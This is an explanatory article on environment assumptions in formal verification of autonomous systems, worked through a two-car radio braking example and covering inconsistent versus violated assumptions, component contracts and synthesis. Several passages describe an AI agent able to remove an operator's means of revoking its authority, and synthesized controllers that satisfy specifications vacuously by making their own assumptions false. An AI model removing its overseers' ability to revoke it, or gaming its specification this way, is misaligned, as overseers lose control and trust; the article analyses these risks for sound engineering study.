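# Environment assumptions in verifying autonomous systems: contradictions found at design time and violations found at run time

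## What a proof about an autonomous system takes for granted

An autonomous system is a machine that chooses its own actions for at least part of its work, without a person approving each one. Examples include driverless cars, drones that inspect mines, and robots that hand parts to factory workers. Formal verification is one way to show that such a machine is safe. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (2025) defines it as using mathematical methods to prove or disprove that a system meets a formal specification, a requirement written in a notation exact enough for a program to work with.

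Engineers want proofs because testing alone is not enough. Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, estimate that human drivers cause roughly one death per million hours of driving, and that showing by test driving that a machine causes only one per billion hours would take about thirty billion miles. The count would have to start again after any change to the planning software. A proof covers every case allowed by a written description of the machine and its surroundings, but it does not cover events on the road that the description leaves out.

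### Model checking and theorem proving

In model checking, engineers describe the system as a set of states and the possible steps between them. A program then generates every run the description allows and tests the requirement on each one. Dennis, in *Verifying Autonomous Systems*, gives an example small enough to check by hand. A robot's decision-making software has two rules: stop if there is an obstacle, and follow the path if there is a path. Other software has already reduced the sensor data to two yes-or-no facts, obstacle and path, which gives four situations to check. The requirement is that the robot tries to stop whenever the software registers an obstacle. If the programmer gave the path rule higher priority, the robot drives on when both an obstacle and a path are present, and the checker finds that run. Dennis reports that errors like this, where several things happen at once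 and the priorities are wrong, are typical of what model checking catches. The method is limited by the number of situations, which grows very fast as facts and steps are added. Engineers also have to simplify continuously varying positions and speeds before this kind of checker can enumerate the situations.

In theorem proving, a person, usually with a program's help, deduces the requirement step by step from the description of the system, and the program checks each step. Because this method doesn't enumerate cases, it can handle continuous motion and unlimited time. *Verification of Autonomous Neural Car Control with KeYmaera X* (Prebet, Teuber and Platzer, 2025) introduces its theorem prover with a deliberately simple car that moves along a line and must keep its position p above zero. The controller sets the velocity v directly, chooses again at least every T seconds, and may choose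 only a velocity for which p + Tv > 0. If p is positive when the controller chooses, the car then moves at constant velocity from p towards p + Tv for at most T seconds. Both positions are positive, so the car never reaches zero, and p is still positive at the next choice. By induction, the car stays above zero forever, for any positive T and any positive starting point. The proof is short because it assumes that the car changes velocity instantly and that the controller always chooses again within T seconds.

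### The surroundings as part of the proof

*Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, 2017) describes formal verification as having three inputs: a model S of the system, a model E of its environment, and the property Φ that S should have in E. The output is yes or no, and a no usually comes with a counterexample, a run in which the property fails. In the fields where formal verification has worked best, such as device drivers, the boundary between S and E is clear, and engineers need to place only a few loose constraints on E's behavior.

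The requirement "never hit the car ahead" is as much about the car ahead as about the car under test. Whether it holds depends on how hard the leading car can brake, how well the tyres grip and how late a warning can come. If engineers set no limits on these, the requirement always fails, because any car following at an ordinary distance would hit a car that could stop instantly from motorway speed. Engineers therefore write an environment model, a formal description of everything outside the system that the proof relies on: physics, other road users, networks and people. Each statement in the model that must be true for the proof to apply is an environment assumption.

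The amount of detail such a model needs varies widely. Sifakis (2018), in *Autonomous Systems*, treats the environment as a state machine in which the agent triggers some actions and others happen without it. A good plan has to work whichever of those other actions occur. A thermostat's environment is a room and a heater. A self-driving car's environment includes nearby vehicles and obstacles, traffic signals and communication equipment, and vehicles enter and leave it unpredictably. Seshia and colleagues doubt that anyone can list all the variables in rush-hour city traffic. If the modeller allows E every conceivable behaviour, the checker reports so many spurious faults that the real ones are hard to find. The modeller therefore has to rule out some behaviours, and the proof is only as reliable as the judgement that they will not happen.

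Dennis describes a cruise control program whose verification result depended on the assumptions made about its environment. The software originally overrode drivers who tried to accelerate when it was unsafe. Dennis removed the override and checked the program against two environment models. The program failed when events could arrive in any combination, but passed under the assumptions that drivers accelerate only when it is safe and never press both pedals at once.

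*Formal Verification of Autonomous Vehicle Platooning* (2016) models convoys in which each car automatically follows the one in front. The model includes the radio link the cars depend on as a separate component, alongside the vehicles and their decision-making software. Dennis explains that this makes it possible to prove that a car joins the convoy within the desired time, given assumptions about how long the vehicles take to move into place and how long messages take to arrive.

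### The conditional form of a guarantee

That "given" is present in every result of the kind. Gopinath (2026), in *AI Alignment as a Systems Problem*, writes the general form as

A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P

Here A₁ to Aₙ are the assumptions, ∧ means "and", P is the property, and ⊢ means that P follows logically from the assumptions to its left. A property proved under such assumptions is a guarantee. Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, call this the assumption/guarantee style and find that it underlies many specifications, whichever technique the engineers use.

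The main theorem of Prebet and colleagues is a full-grown specimen. It concerns two cars in a single lane, and in the case where the controlled car is behind, its premises include the following:

- neither car reverses or exceeds a top speed;
- the rear car observes the other and decides at least once every T seconds;
- the rear car can always brake at some minimum rate, and the front car never brakes harder than some maximum rate;
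- at the start there is enough room for the rear car to stop in time.

The conclusion is that the cars never collide, however long the trip. Most of the theorem consists of the premises this conclusion depends on. The premise about the starting distance is necessary because the cars could otherwise start so close together that no controller could prevent a crash.

The formula does not establish whether the assumptions A₁ to Aₙ are true. Gopinath points out that if one of them becomes false while the system is running, the proof is still valid. It no longer applies to that system, however, and an engineer will not find the problem by checking the derivation for mistakes.

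Some of what a proof relies on does not appear among the Aᵢ. AI agents recently wrote a compression program together with its proof in Lean, a programming language that is also a proof checker. The theorem states that decompression restores the original data if the data is smaller than one gigabyte. In *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, a blogger describes setting another AI agent to attack the program. In 105 million test runs, the agent found no memory errors in the verified code, but it found a fault in an unverified file-reading module and another in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped formal verification in a set of cryptographic libraries, nine of them in code without proofs.

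A proof checker can have bugs. In August 2026 a security advisory, Brossard's *Lean 4 kernel soundness bug* (2026), described a flaw that let hostile code get a proof of 0 = 1 past Lean's core checking program. Lean's developers had fixed it within days. An attacker had to run code inside the checker, so a team proving properties of its own design was at little risk. The checker's soundness is still one of a proof's assumptions, though hardly anyone writes it down.

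### Two cars and a radio link

An example with round numbers shows how assumptions enter a derivation. A follower car drives behind a leader car in the same lane. Both travel at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and both brake at 6 m/s². The leader radios its position, its speed and whether it is braking every 50 ms. The delay bound is the assumption that every message arrives within 100 ms of being sent. When the follower receives a message that the leader is braking, it commands full braking, and its brakes act 100 ms later.

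The follower has no radar, camera or other distance sensor, so its braking depends entirely on the radio link. This is a simplification, since a real car would have at least one such sensor and could brake without waiting for a message.

The property P is that the gap between the two bumpers never falls below zero. The gap needed when the leader starts to brake depends on how long the follower takes to start braking too. In the worst case, the leader brakes just after sending a message, so the follower learns of it only from the next one. That message leaves 50 ms later and takes up to 100 ms to arrive, and the follower's brakes take another 100 ms to engage. The follower therefore starts braking at most 50 + 100 + 100 = 250 ms after the leader.

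A car that brakes from speed v at a constant rate b covers a distance of v²/2b before it stops, which here is 625/12, or about 52.1 m. The leader covers those 52.1 m. The follower first covers 25 × 0.25 = 6.25 m at full speed and then the same 52.1 m. A starting gap of 6.25 m therefore suffices, provided that the cars do not touch earlier on. They do not, because from the moment the leader brakes the follower is never the slower car, so the gap only shrinks and is smallest when both stand still. (At exactly 6.25 m the bumpers meet at zero speed. A real design would add a margin.)

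Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give a general formula for the smallest safe distance, of which this is a special case:

d = vᵣρ + ½aρ² + (vᵣ + aρ)²/2b₁ − v_f²/2b₂

In this formula, vᵣ and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. During that time the rear car accelerates at a rate of at most a, and afterwards it brakes at a rate of at least b₁, while the front car brakes at a rate of at most b₂. If the result is negative, the safe distance is zero. If the speeds are equal, b₁ = b₂ and a = 0, all terms but the first vanish or cancel, and d is speed times response time. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a later formal study of the same rule, proves that any distance even slightly smaller than d permits a collision.

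The formula also shows how the 6.25 m depends on its assumptions. If the follower is still accelerating at 2 m/s² during the 250 ms, the safe gap grows to 8.4 m. If the leader can brake at 8 m/s² and the follower only at 6, it grows to 19.3 m. The assumption of equal brakes is easy to miss in the description of the example, but this difference in braking adds about 13 m, twice the distance added by all the radio and brake delays together. When both cars brake at the same rate, the rate cancels out, so two cars that can manage only 3 m/s² on a wet road still need 6.25 m. A dry road matters because it makes equal braking plausible, while a wet patch may lie under only one of the cars.

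The derivation used all of the following, and the description of the example contained only the first five.

| Assumption | Its part in the derivation |
|---|---|
| Both cars travel at 25 m/s when the leader starts to brake | Gives 25 × 0.25 and makes the braking distances comparable |
| The leader sends its state every 50 ms | Limits the wait for a message that reports the braking |
| Every message arrives within 100 ms | Limits the transit time, and rules out lost messages |
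| The follower's brakes act 100 ms after the command | Completes the 250 ms |
| Both cars brake at 6 m/s² | Makes the two braking distances cancel |
| The gap is at least 6.25 m when the leader starts to brake | Provides the starting point; without a distance sensor, the follower can only calculate the gap from reported positions |
| The road is dry, with the same grip and slope under both cars | Keeps the braking rates equal |
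| The messages are truthful, and nobody forges or alters them | Lets the follower rely on the radio alone |
| The leader slows only by braking and does not run into anything | Ensures that the leader needs its full 52.1 m to stop |
| The follower does not accelerate before its brakes act | Keeps the distance covered in 250 ms to 6.25 m |
| The follower's computer issues the command as soon as a message arrives | Adds nothing to the 250 ms |
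| The brakes reach full force at once and hold it to a standstill | Justifies v²/2b |
| Neither car reverses, and no third vehicle moves in between | Leaves only one gap to consider |

The entries about the follower's own computer and brakes belong to the model of the system. Those about the leader, the road and the radio are environment assumptions, and the follower's designers control none of them. For example, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues point out that the rear car cannot know exactly how hard the front car can brake. A cautious designer could assume a very high value, but at the extreme the follower would have to treat every car ahead as stationary, and traffic would no longer flow. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues want regulators to set the value.

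### From the model to the road

So far the 6.25 m is a fact about equations. Li, Faghfoorian and Ruchkin (2025), in *What Does It Take to Get Guarantees?*, a survey of 423 assumptions from 104 research papers, set out what it takes to turn such a fact into one about vehicles. They distinguish an abstract guarantee, written Ĝ, which is a property of a model, from an operational guarantee, G, which is a property of the deployed system in its real surroundings. Their rule for getting from one to the other is

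(m, x ⊨ Ĝ) ∧ (u ⊨ A) ⇒ (w, e ⊨ G)

The sign ⊨ means "satisfies" and ⇒ means "implies". The letters, with their counterparts in the two-car example, are these:

- m is the model: the equations of motion and the timing rules.
- x stands for the material from design time that goes with the model, such as test logs or training data. Here it would be the brake tests and radio measurements behind the figures of 6 m/s² and 100 ms.
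- w is the real system, the follower as the factory built it.
- e is the environment in operation: the actual leader, the road, the weather and the radio traffic of the day.
- u is all four together, (w, e, m, x).
- A is the assumption that links them, a statement about u that can turn out true or false.

If the model has the property, and the assumptions that tie the model to reality are true of this system in this place, then the real system has the property too. The derivation of the 6.25 metres shows that the model m has the property, and it requires no car. Gopinath's A₁ to Aₙ are premises within m, and A includes the claim that they are true of w and e. Rechecking the arithmetic does not support that claim.

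When A is false, Ĝ remains true, but the proof no longer establishes G. Suppose network congestion delays a message by more than 100 ms. The cars may still avoid a collision, because the leader may not brake just then or the gap may happen to be 20 m, but the engineers can no longer use this proof to rule one out.

A and Ĝ can differ before any vehicle reaches a road. Prebet and colleagues proved their theorem for the written specification of a highway-driving problem, and wanted to apply it to neural networks that drive cars in the accompanying simulator. In the specification, "brake" always slows a moving car. In the simulator's default configuration, the same command lowered a target speed by one step, and a separate controller then brought the car to the new target. A car travelling at 10 with a target of 20 therefore responded to "brake" by speeding up to 15. The theorem was correct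 but did not apply to the networks supplied with the simulator, so the team had to train a new one whose commands directly controlled the car's acceleration.

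## How contradictory assumptions differ from false ones

In that simulator, a sound theorem met a car for which one of its premises was false. A theorem can also be useless because its premises contradict one another, and then no choice of car or road will help. Gopinath treats these as separate obligations. Anyone who relies on a conditional proof A₁ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ ⊢ P has to show that the assumptions can be true together, and also that they are true of the system in use. Gopinath writes the obligation of consistency as

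∃M : M ⊨ A₁ ∧ A₂ ∧ … ∧ Aₙ

which means that there is some M that satisfies all the assumptions. M is an interpretation: a situation described in the terms of the model, which nobody needs to have observed. In the two-car example, a single run on paper is enough. Both cars travel at 25 m/s with a gap of 10 m, every message takes 40 ms, the leader brakes, and the other assumptions hold as well. This run shows that the assumptions are consistent, but it is no evidence about the radio on any real motorway.

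A set of assumptions is an inconsistency if they cannot all be true, whatever the world is like. An external violation occurs when a consistent assumption is false during operation.

Li and colleagues require every assumption to be a statement that can turn out true or false. They left "the environment behaves reasonably" out of their survey because nothing would count as violating it. However, they apply this test to one assumption at a time, and assumptions that pass it can still contradict one another.

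### Why a contradiction proves everything

Suppose a security engineer adds digital signatures to the two-car example. The radio unit now checks each signature before passing the message on, so the engineer adds to the environment model the assumption that no message arrives sooner than 120 ms after the leader sends it. The model still includes the earlier assumption that every message arrives within 100 ms. Both assumptions can hold if the leader never sends a message, but the model also includes the assumption that the leader sends its state every 50 ms. The three assumptions together are contradictory, although any two of them are consistent.

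Together, the delay bound and the signature check imply every statement. Let L be "this message arrives within 100 ms" and let Q be any statement. The delay bound implies L, so "L or Q" follows, because an "or" needs only one true side. The signature check implies "not L", which leaves Q. If Q is "a gap of zero metres is enough", the model implies that the cars may drive bumper to bumper, and the same argument with a different Q shows that it also implies no gap is enough.

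A model checker also reports success when no run satisfies the assumptions, because it finds no counterexample. Such a proof is vacuous, meaning that it is formally valid but no situation satisfies its assumptions or triggers its requirement.

Recent work on machine-written logic contains many cases of contradictory assumptions. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a combinatorics problem whose Lean translation assumed that no number smaller than N was a period of a certain word. The opposite was trivial to prove in Lean, so a prover could derive a contradiction from the hypotheses and complete the proof without doing any combinatorics.

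*Prove What You Can* (2026) shows how contradictory premises can affect a prover's verdicts. In its experiment, a prover revised the answers to reasoning problems that software had translated from English into logic. The prover changed 378 answers, 52 of them wrongly. In 41 of those 52, the translated premises contradicted one another, so the prover could have derived either the statement or its negation. It tried the statement first and marked all 41 as true. Another 28 changes also rested on contradictory premises and were correct only because the right answer happened to be "true". A correct verdict therefore does not show that the premises were consistent. In 17 cases the software had translated "either … or" as allowing both, a mistake that a person writing an environment model could also make.

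These rates are for automatic translation and do not apply to models of roads and radios, but contradictory assumptions are probably hard to notice by reading in those models too. In *Beyond LLM Judge*, Mei and Douglas (2026) report a theorem that AI reviewers had passed as faithful to its mathematical source. Two hypotheses, about the completeness and the order of a function's zeros, could not both hold, but no one noticed until someone examined the proof.

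In an engineering model the conflict may be less direct. In Gopinath's example, an AI agent acts with authority from a human operator. One statement guarantees that the operator can always revoke this authority, and another describes an interface through which the agent can remove every means of revocation. Gopinath adds that whether the statements conflict depends on exactly how the interface and its timing are defined. They conflict if "always" covers every state that the rules permit, because the rules permit a state with no means of revocation. If it covers only what actually happens, both statements hold for as long as the agent does not use the interface. A delay could also reconcile them, for instance if a removal took effect only after the operator had had time to respond.

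Gopinath's own formal model of a supervised team of agents has a similar problem. The supervisor can withdraw an agent's autonomy without any agent's consent, but only if the supervisor's voting rule accepts the change. Gopinath used Lean to confirm that the model also allows a rule that refuses every change. Guaranteeing that the supervisor can revoke autonomy therefore requires a further proof about the voting rule.

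### What happens when a consistent assumption is false

The cruise control program that Dennis verified under the assumption of careful drivers is an example of an external violation. Ferrando, Dennis and colleagues (2018), in *Recognising Assumption Violations in Autonomous Systems Verification*, ran the program in a simple motorway simulator and found that a driver who accelerated in unsafe conditions could cause a crash. The crash did not refute the verification result, which covered only drivers who do not accelerate in unsafe conditions.

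Such assumptions can make verification faster, which gives engineers a practical reason to accept them. When events could arrive in any combination, checking the original version of the program took about twenty minutes and explored 949 states. With the assumptions about drivers, the check took under five minutes and explored 355 states.

Maoz and Ringert (2016), in *Synthesizing a Lego Forklift Controller in GR(1)*, broke a timing assumption themselves. They used synthesis, in which a tool constructs a controller from written assumptions and guarantees that is correct whenever the assumptions hold. Their controller read its sensors, issued commands and then waited two seconds, long enough for the fork to finish moving. When they ran the same controller without the wait, the forklift drove over cargo it should have lifted. At a station it began to set cargo down, finished only after driving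 off, registered the cargo as an obstacle and tried to get clear of it. The controller still met its specification, so correcting the program line by line would have been pointless. Maoz and Ringert instead gave the lift motor a signal to report that it had finished, added two assumptions and two guarantees about this signal, and synthesized a new controller.

The original proof also doesn't limit how badly a system may behave once an assumption has failed. *How to Handle Assumptions in Synthesis* (Bloem, Ehlers and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a flight control system that must work correctly as long as fewer than 100 planes arrive at once. If 101 arrive, a synthesized controller could stop serving any of them and still satisfy this conditional specification. If engineers want it to serve as many planes as possible, they have to specify that separately.

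| | Inconsistency | External violation |
|---|---|---|
| What settles the question | Logic | Observation of the system and its surroundings |
| When engineers can know | In principle, once the assumptions are on paper | Sometimes before release, often only in operation |
| What becomes of the proof | Valid but empty; the same premises also prove the opposite | Valid, but inapplicable while the assumption is false |
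| Who can repair it | The authors of the model | The designers, the operators, or whoever controls that part of the world, such as a network's owner |
| How | Correct or remove an assumption and prove the property again | Change the surroundings, restrict the use, or prove the property from a weaker assumption |

### Conflicts that appear when components meet

Suppliers of car parts can state what each part needs and what it does. Benveniste, Caillaud and Passerone (2007), in *A Generic Model of Contracts for Embedded Systems*, call this pair a contract (A, G), where A is the assumption and G is the promise. They call a set of components incompatible if every environment violates at least one component's assumption.

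Suppose the follower's supplier assumes the delay bound, while the leader's supplier wants to save radio capacity. The leader's supplier therefore designs the radio unit to collect four messages and send them together, assuming that receivers can wait. The messages come 50 ms apart, so the oldest is already 150 ms old when the packet leaves. Each contract is consistent on its own, and each supplier could build a part that honours it. But when the follower is paired with this leader, the follower's assumption is false in every environment. The inconsistency is between the two contracts, so it can be found only by examining them together.

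Joining components can also remove assumptions. Benveniste and colleagues treat every assumption and promise as a set of runs, and give the assumption of a joined pair as

A = (A₁ ∩ A₂) ∪ ¬(G₁ ∩ G₂)

Here ∩ gives the runs in both sets, ∪ gives the runs in either set, and ¬ gives the runs outside a set. The environment has to satisfy both assumptions, except in runs that the components rule out by keeping their promises. If the leader promises to send its state every 50 ms, any run with a longer gap between messages lies outside G₂, so the environment no longer has to satisfy the follower's assumption about the 50 ms.

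A manufacturer that assembles both components can compare their contracts before release. Two cars from different manufacturers may first meet on a motorway, in which case their components come together only in operation. *Assured AI-Native Network Control Loops* (2026) raises the same concern about AI controllers that share a communications network, where incompatible assumptions about the environment can lead to a bad outcome for the whole system. Checking whether two such contracts conflict is still a matter of logic, but it requires access to both.

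### Rules that clash only after a rare event

Jéron, Markey and colleagues (2020), in *Incremental methods for checking real-time consistency*, give two rules for a system that answers requests:

- R₁: the system responds to every request 3 to 4 time units after it arrives.
- R₂: when a repair begins, the system switches off 5 time units later and cannot respond for 3 time units.

Suppose a repair begins at time 0 and a request arrives at time 3. The response is due at time 6 or 7, but the system is off from time 5 to time 8. At time 3 nothing has broken either rule, yet every possible continuation breaks one of them.

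Both rules hold in any history without such a request, so they are not inconsistent as defined above. Together they imply that nobody sends a request at such a moment, which neither rule states. Such a request is therefore an external violation of an assumption that nobody wrote down, though logic could have revealed that assumption before release. Jéron and colleagues check for this with a stricter property called rt-consistency, which requires that any finite history that has not yet broken a rule can continue forever without breaking one.

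R₁ and R₂ fail this check. They pass once Jéron and colleagues add a rule that no request arrives during the 5 time units after a repair begins. This removes the conflict, but the new rule is about the people or machines that send requests. If the system does not control them, the engineers have replaced a defect in their rules with an environment assumption, which they can check only by observation.

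### Assumptions that the system itself can break

Bloem and colleagues compare some synthesized systems to a coach who promises the team's owners a win, provided that no player gets injured during the match. The coach can keep the promise either by winning or by injuring a player in the last few minutes.

In the formal version, a client requests a service and a system grants it. The assumption is that the client keeps making requests forever but never repeats a request before receiving a grant. The guarantee is that every request gets a grant in the next step. A system that never grants anything satisfies this specification, because after one request the client must either ask again too early or stop asking, and both make the assumption false.

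Majumdar, Piterman and Schmuck (2019), in *Environmentally-friendly GR(1) Synthesis*, used an existing synthesis tool to produce a controller that can make its own environment assumption false. Two robots share a maze of six cells. The controlled robot has to keep visiting the upper left and lower right corners, and the specification assumes that the other robot keeps visiting the other two. Without this assumption, the other robot could stop in the middle and block the way permanently. In the tool's solution, the controlled robot can wait for the other robot to move up, then drive into the lower left corner and stay there forever. The other robot can no longer reach that corner, so the assumption is false and the specification no longer requires the controlled robot to visit its own two corners.

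The assumptions about the other robot and the client are each consistent, but neither can hold when combined with a description of the finished controller, so the proof is vacuous. Engineers can find this before release only if they test the assumptions together with the system, not just against one another. Majumdar and colleagues instead change the synthesis method so that the other robot can always do what the specification assumes. *Environment Assumptions for Synthesis* (2008) presents an algorithm that computes assumptions the environment can fulfil.

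In practice, the system's influence on its environment is often a matter of degree. The delay bound may hold on a quiet radio channel, but if the follower reacts to each late message by asking the leader to repeat it, the repeats add traffic and more messages arrive late. If the environment model describes how delay depends on traffic, analysis can reveal this danger. If the model contains only the fixed figure of 100 ms, the engineers will discover the danger only when it happens. *Grand Challenges in the Verification of Autonomous Systems* (2024) lists changes that a system causes in its own environment as one of the main sources of uncertainty in verification. The system can also affect the operator's right to revoke, on the weaker reading of "always", because the right then lasts as long as the agent chooses not to remove it.

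### How far "detectable only at run time" is right

Analysis before release can miss inconsistencies, and some external violations can be detected before run time. Gopinath points out that in some expressive languages, no procedure can decide for every set of assumptions whether it is consistent. Analysis also misses a conflict between real interfaces if the model omits the relevant feature.

Engineers know that some assumptions are false before the system runs. The two-car derivation assumes that brakes reach full force at once, which no car's brakes do. Anyone who builds the follower has to correct the figure or add a margin. Engineers find other violations in trials. Ferrando and colleagues propose checking the real environment against the model during testing, so that developers can revise the assumptions and verify the program again before release.

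Measurement before release can also show that a violation is likely. The leader sends 20 messages a second, or 72,000 an hour. If trials suggest that one message in a million takes longer than 100 ms, the follower should receive a late message about once in fourteen hours of driving. A single late message in a trial refutes the assumption that every message arrives within 100 ms under that trial's conditions, but no number of punctual messages can prove that the assumption will hold on the road. Engineers cannot determine from the trials which message will be late on a given journey, whether it will be the one that reports the leader's braking, or whether next year's radio traffic will resemble this year's.

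Some violations cannot be detected even in operation. Gopinath mentions assumptions about people's motives and about future institutions, which may be impossible to check directly. Bloem and colleagues identify a more technical case, an assumption that something will happen eventually, with no deadline. If it has not happened yet, the observer may not have waited long enough. For example, the improved forklift depends on the assumption that the lift motor will eventually report that it has finished. The forklift stands still until it receives the report. If the motor jams, the forklift will stand there indefinitely, and its sensor record will never prove the assumption false.

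## Writing the environment model and its assumptions

Eight of the thirteen assumptions behind the two-car example appeared only when someone worked through the arithmetic and asked what had to be true at each step. Engineers who write an environment model do this on purpose, before anyone relies on the proof. Each assumption should be a separate statement that an observation could refute, where possible one made by the system's own sensors while it runs.

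### Finding the assumptions

A model checker can help engineers find the assumptions they need. Dinh and Holvoet, in *A framework for verifying autonomous robotic agents against environment assumptions*, verify the decision-making software of a drone that inspects pylons. They restrict what the drone's surroundings can do by writing assumptions, instead of building a detailed model. The assumptions are written in linear temporal logic, which adds operators such as "always" and "eventually" to ordinary logic. When the checker finds a run in which the requirement fails, the engineers decide whether the software is at fault or the run could never happen. If the run could never happen, they add an assumption that rules it out. Some of these runs revealed failures that Dinh and Holvoet had not thought of at design time.

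Each of their requirements has its own list of assumptions. The requirement that the drone always lands at its landing site assumes, among other things, that the drone starts on the ground at that site, that it changes location only while flying, and that its altitude drops to zero only when it executes its landing action. The last assumption excludes a drone that falls out of the sky, so the proof does not cover that case. The requirement that the drone eventually visits every inspection point needs further assumptions, namely that the operator eventually starts the mission and never aborts it, and that from some moment on nothing blocks the way.

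Like the forklift's assumption about its motor, the assumption "the operator eventually starts the mission" sets no deadline, so no observation can refute it. Adding a deadline, as in "the operator starts the mission within ten minutes", makes the assumption stronger but also makes it possible to refute with a clock.

Engineers also have to decide where the system ends and the environment begins. If they make assumptions about ready-made facts, such as "obstacle" and "path" in Dennis's robot example, they take for granted the software that extracts those facts from the sensor data. Dinh and Holvoet include in the verified system the code that turns a battery reading into "ok", "low" or "critical". Their assumptions are about the reading itself, so the checker can find a mistake in the thresholds, but the check is harder. If the readings are real numbers, the checker searches only for failures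 up to a certain length and may miss a longer one. Rounding the readings to a limited range of whole numbers allows a complete search but makes the model cruder.

Some assumptions are refutable in principle even though the system cannot observe whether they hold. The follower can detect when a message arrives, but it can measure the delay only if the message carries a timestamp and the two cars' clocks agree, which is another assumption. Without timestamps, the follower can still measure the time between arrivals. If the leader sends a message every 50 ms and each takes at most 100 ms to arrive, this time never exceeds 150 ms, so a longer gap means that at least one of the two assumptions is false. A steady stream of messages does not show that the delay limit holds, because every message might be a second old.

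### What published proofs assume

Li and colleagues examined the assumptions that researchers wrote down in 104 papers published between 2014 and 2024. The papers cover control (36 papers), verification (43) and runtime assurance (25), which studies how to keep guarantees valid during operation. Li and colleagues looked for the word "assume" and phrases such as "given" and "provided that", and recorded each guarantee, the assumptions behind it and what the paper said would happen if the assumptions failed. They found 423 assumptions and 321 guarantees. They labelled each assumption with one or more of 14 tags, applying 637 tags in total, and grouped the 14 tags into four categories.

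| Category | Share of labels | What it covers | An instance in the two-car example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Modelling | 53.8% | How the mathematics represents the system, and how faithfully; properties of neural networks | The formula v²/2b describes the real brakes |
| External constraints | 19.0% | Other agents, people, faults and attacks, and tools such as simulators | Nobody forges messages |
| Physical | 18.7% | Physics, the limits of brakes and motors, the starting state, timing | The delay bound |
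| Interface and estimation | 8.5% | Sensing and perception | The positions that the cars measure are accurate |

The follower calculates the gap from the cars' positions, but none of the thirteen assumptions covers how accurate those positions are. If each position can be wrong by 1 m, the true gap may be 2 m smaller than the calculated one, so the follower has to keep a calculated gap of 8.25 m to be sure of a true gap of 6.25 m. Checking the assumptions against a list of categories helps find omissions like this.

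Timing accounts for less than 6% of the labels. That is weak evidence that researchers neglect it, because Li and colleagues left real-time scheduling out of their survey, along with security and human-machine interaction. They also note that some timing assumptions are part of larger models, which they labelled as abstractions. The result for perception is more worrying, because perception assumptions made up a smaller share of the assumptions behind safety than of those behind feasibility or performance. Safety is the most common guarantee, with 27% of the guarantee labels, and missing an obstacle is an obvious way for a vehicle to become unsafe.

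The percentages depend on people's judgement of which label fits, and the team labelled only 10 to 20% of the material twice as a check. They warn that the broad "abstraction" label, which accounts for 35.5%, may include assumptions that belong under other labels. The survey also covers only published papers, which may omit assumptions to meet a page limit. Engineers at a car maker may record far more assumptions than these papers do, or fewer.

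Li and colleagues ask authors to say whether a guarantee depends on the starting state and, if it does, how large the set of permitted starting states is. For sensors, they want explicit limits on noise, delay and lost readings, with a short analysis of how the guarantee changes as those limits change. They also ask for measurable properties of any neural network in the system, such as how sharply its output can change with its input, and for a standard way of reporting probabilities.

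### One timing assumption in several forms

The delay bound is hard, so a single message that takes 101 ms makes it false. A more tolerant assumption allows some messages to be late or lost but limits how many. *SAW* (2020), which presents a tool for analysing systems with this kind of limit, calls the limit weakly hard. At most m of any K consecutive executions of a task may miss their deadline. This assumption still supports a proof without probability, unlike a statement that messages are usually on time.

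In the two-car example, suppose at least one of any two consecutive messages arrives within 100 ms. In the worst case, the leader brakes just after sending a message and the next one is lost. The one after that leaves 100 ms after the braking began and arrives by 200 ms, and the follower's brakes act by 300 ms. The follower travels 25 × 0.3 = 7.5 m in that time, so the safe gap grows from 6.25 to 7.5 m. Each additional consecutive message that can be lost adds 50 ms to the delay and 1.25 m to the gap.

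If at most two of any ten messages fail, the two may be consecutive, and the gap has to be 8.75 m. The number ten affects how likely the assumption is to hold, but not the gap. *Real-Time scheduling* (2015) gives a more precise assumption, at most two failures in any ten messages and never two in a row, which brings the gap back to 7.5 m.

The notation for these limits is easy to misread. *SAW* uses the pair (2, 10) to mean at most two failures in ten. *Real-Time Hard Peak Age-of-Information Safety with No-Regret Learning* (2026) uses a similar pair to mean at least two successes in ten. An engineer who copies the pair from the first convention into the second weakens the assumption from at least eight punctual messages in ten to at least two, so writing the limit out in words is safer.

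That paper is about the age of data, which is a better way to state what the follower needs. The derivation of the 6.25 m requires only that the newest message the follower holds is never more than 150 ms old, not that every message arrives on time. If that holds, then 150 ms after the leader starts to brake, the follower has a message sent since the braking began, and its brakes act 100 ms later. A lost message does no harm as long as the next one arrives within 50 ms. No weaker assumption about arrivals would be enough for this gap, because if the newest message were older than 150 ms, the leader might have started to brake just after sending it, and the follower would react too late.

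Engineers can also write the assumption as a probability, as the mobile-network industry does for its links. 3GPP's *TS 22.186* (2022), a specification for communication between vehicles, defines reliability as the probability that data gets through within a certain delay. That delay covers only the radio interface, whereas the specification's "end-to-end latency" runs from one application to the other. A reliability figure copied into the two-car model therefore leaves out the time messages spend in the cars' own software. ETSI's *Service requirements for enhanced V2X scenarios* (2026) is a newer version of the same specification, so the written assumption should also name the version it relies on.

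A probabilistic assumption gives a probabilistic guarantee. Suppose one message in a million is late. A gap of 6.25 m is too small if the first message to report the braking is late, and the chance of this is one in a million. A gap of 7.5 m is too small only if two messages in a row are late. If delays are independent, the chance of this is one in a trillion. But congestion tends to delay messages in groups. If half of all late messages are followed by another late one, the chance is one in two million, and the extra 1.25 m only halves the risk. The independence of delays is therefore itself an environment assumption, and it greatly affects the guarantee.

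The figure of one in a million also comes from trials, which may have been lucky. Li and colleagues therefore recommend reporting two levels of risk in the form

Pr_D [ Pr_Ω [guarantee] ≥ 1 − α ] ≥ 1 − δ

Here Ω stands for the chance events of operation and α for the share of journeys on which the guarantee may fail. D stands for data collection, and δ for the risk that the claim about α is wrong because the trials were unrepresentative. An average over all conditions can still mislead. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) has an expert list the relevant conditions, such as bright and dark lighting, and builds a separate probabilistic model of perception for each. A radio model could similarly separate empty roads from traffic jams.

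### How strong to make an assumption

One assumption is stronger than another if it rules out more of the environment's possible behaviours. A stronger assumption leaves fewer cases to prove and permits a stronger guarantee, but the environment violates it more often. The two-car example shows this trade-off in metres.

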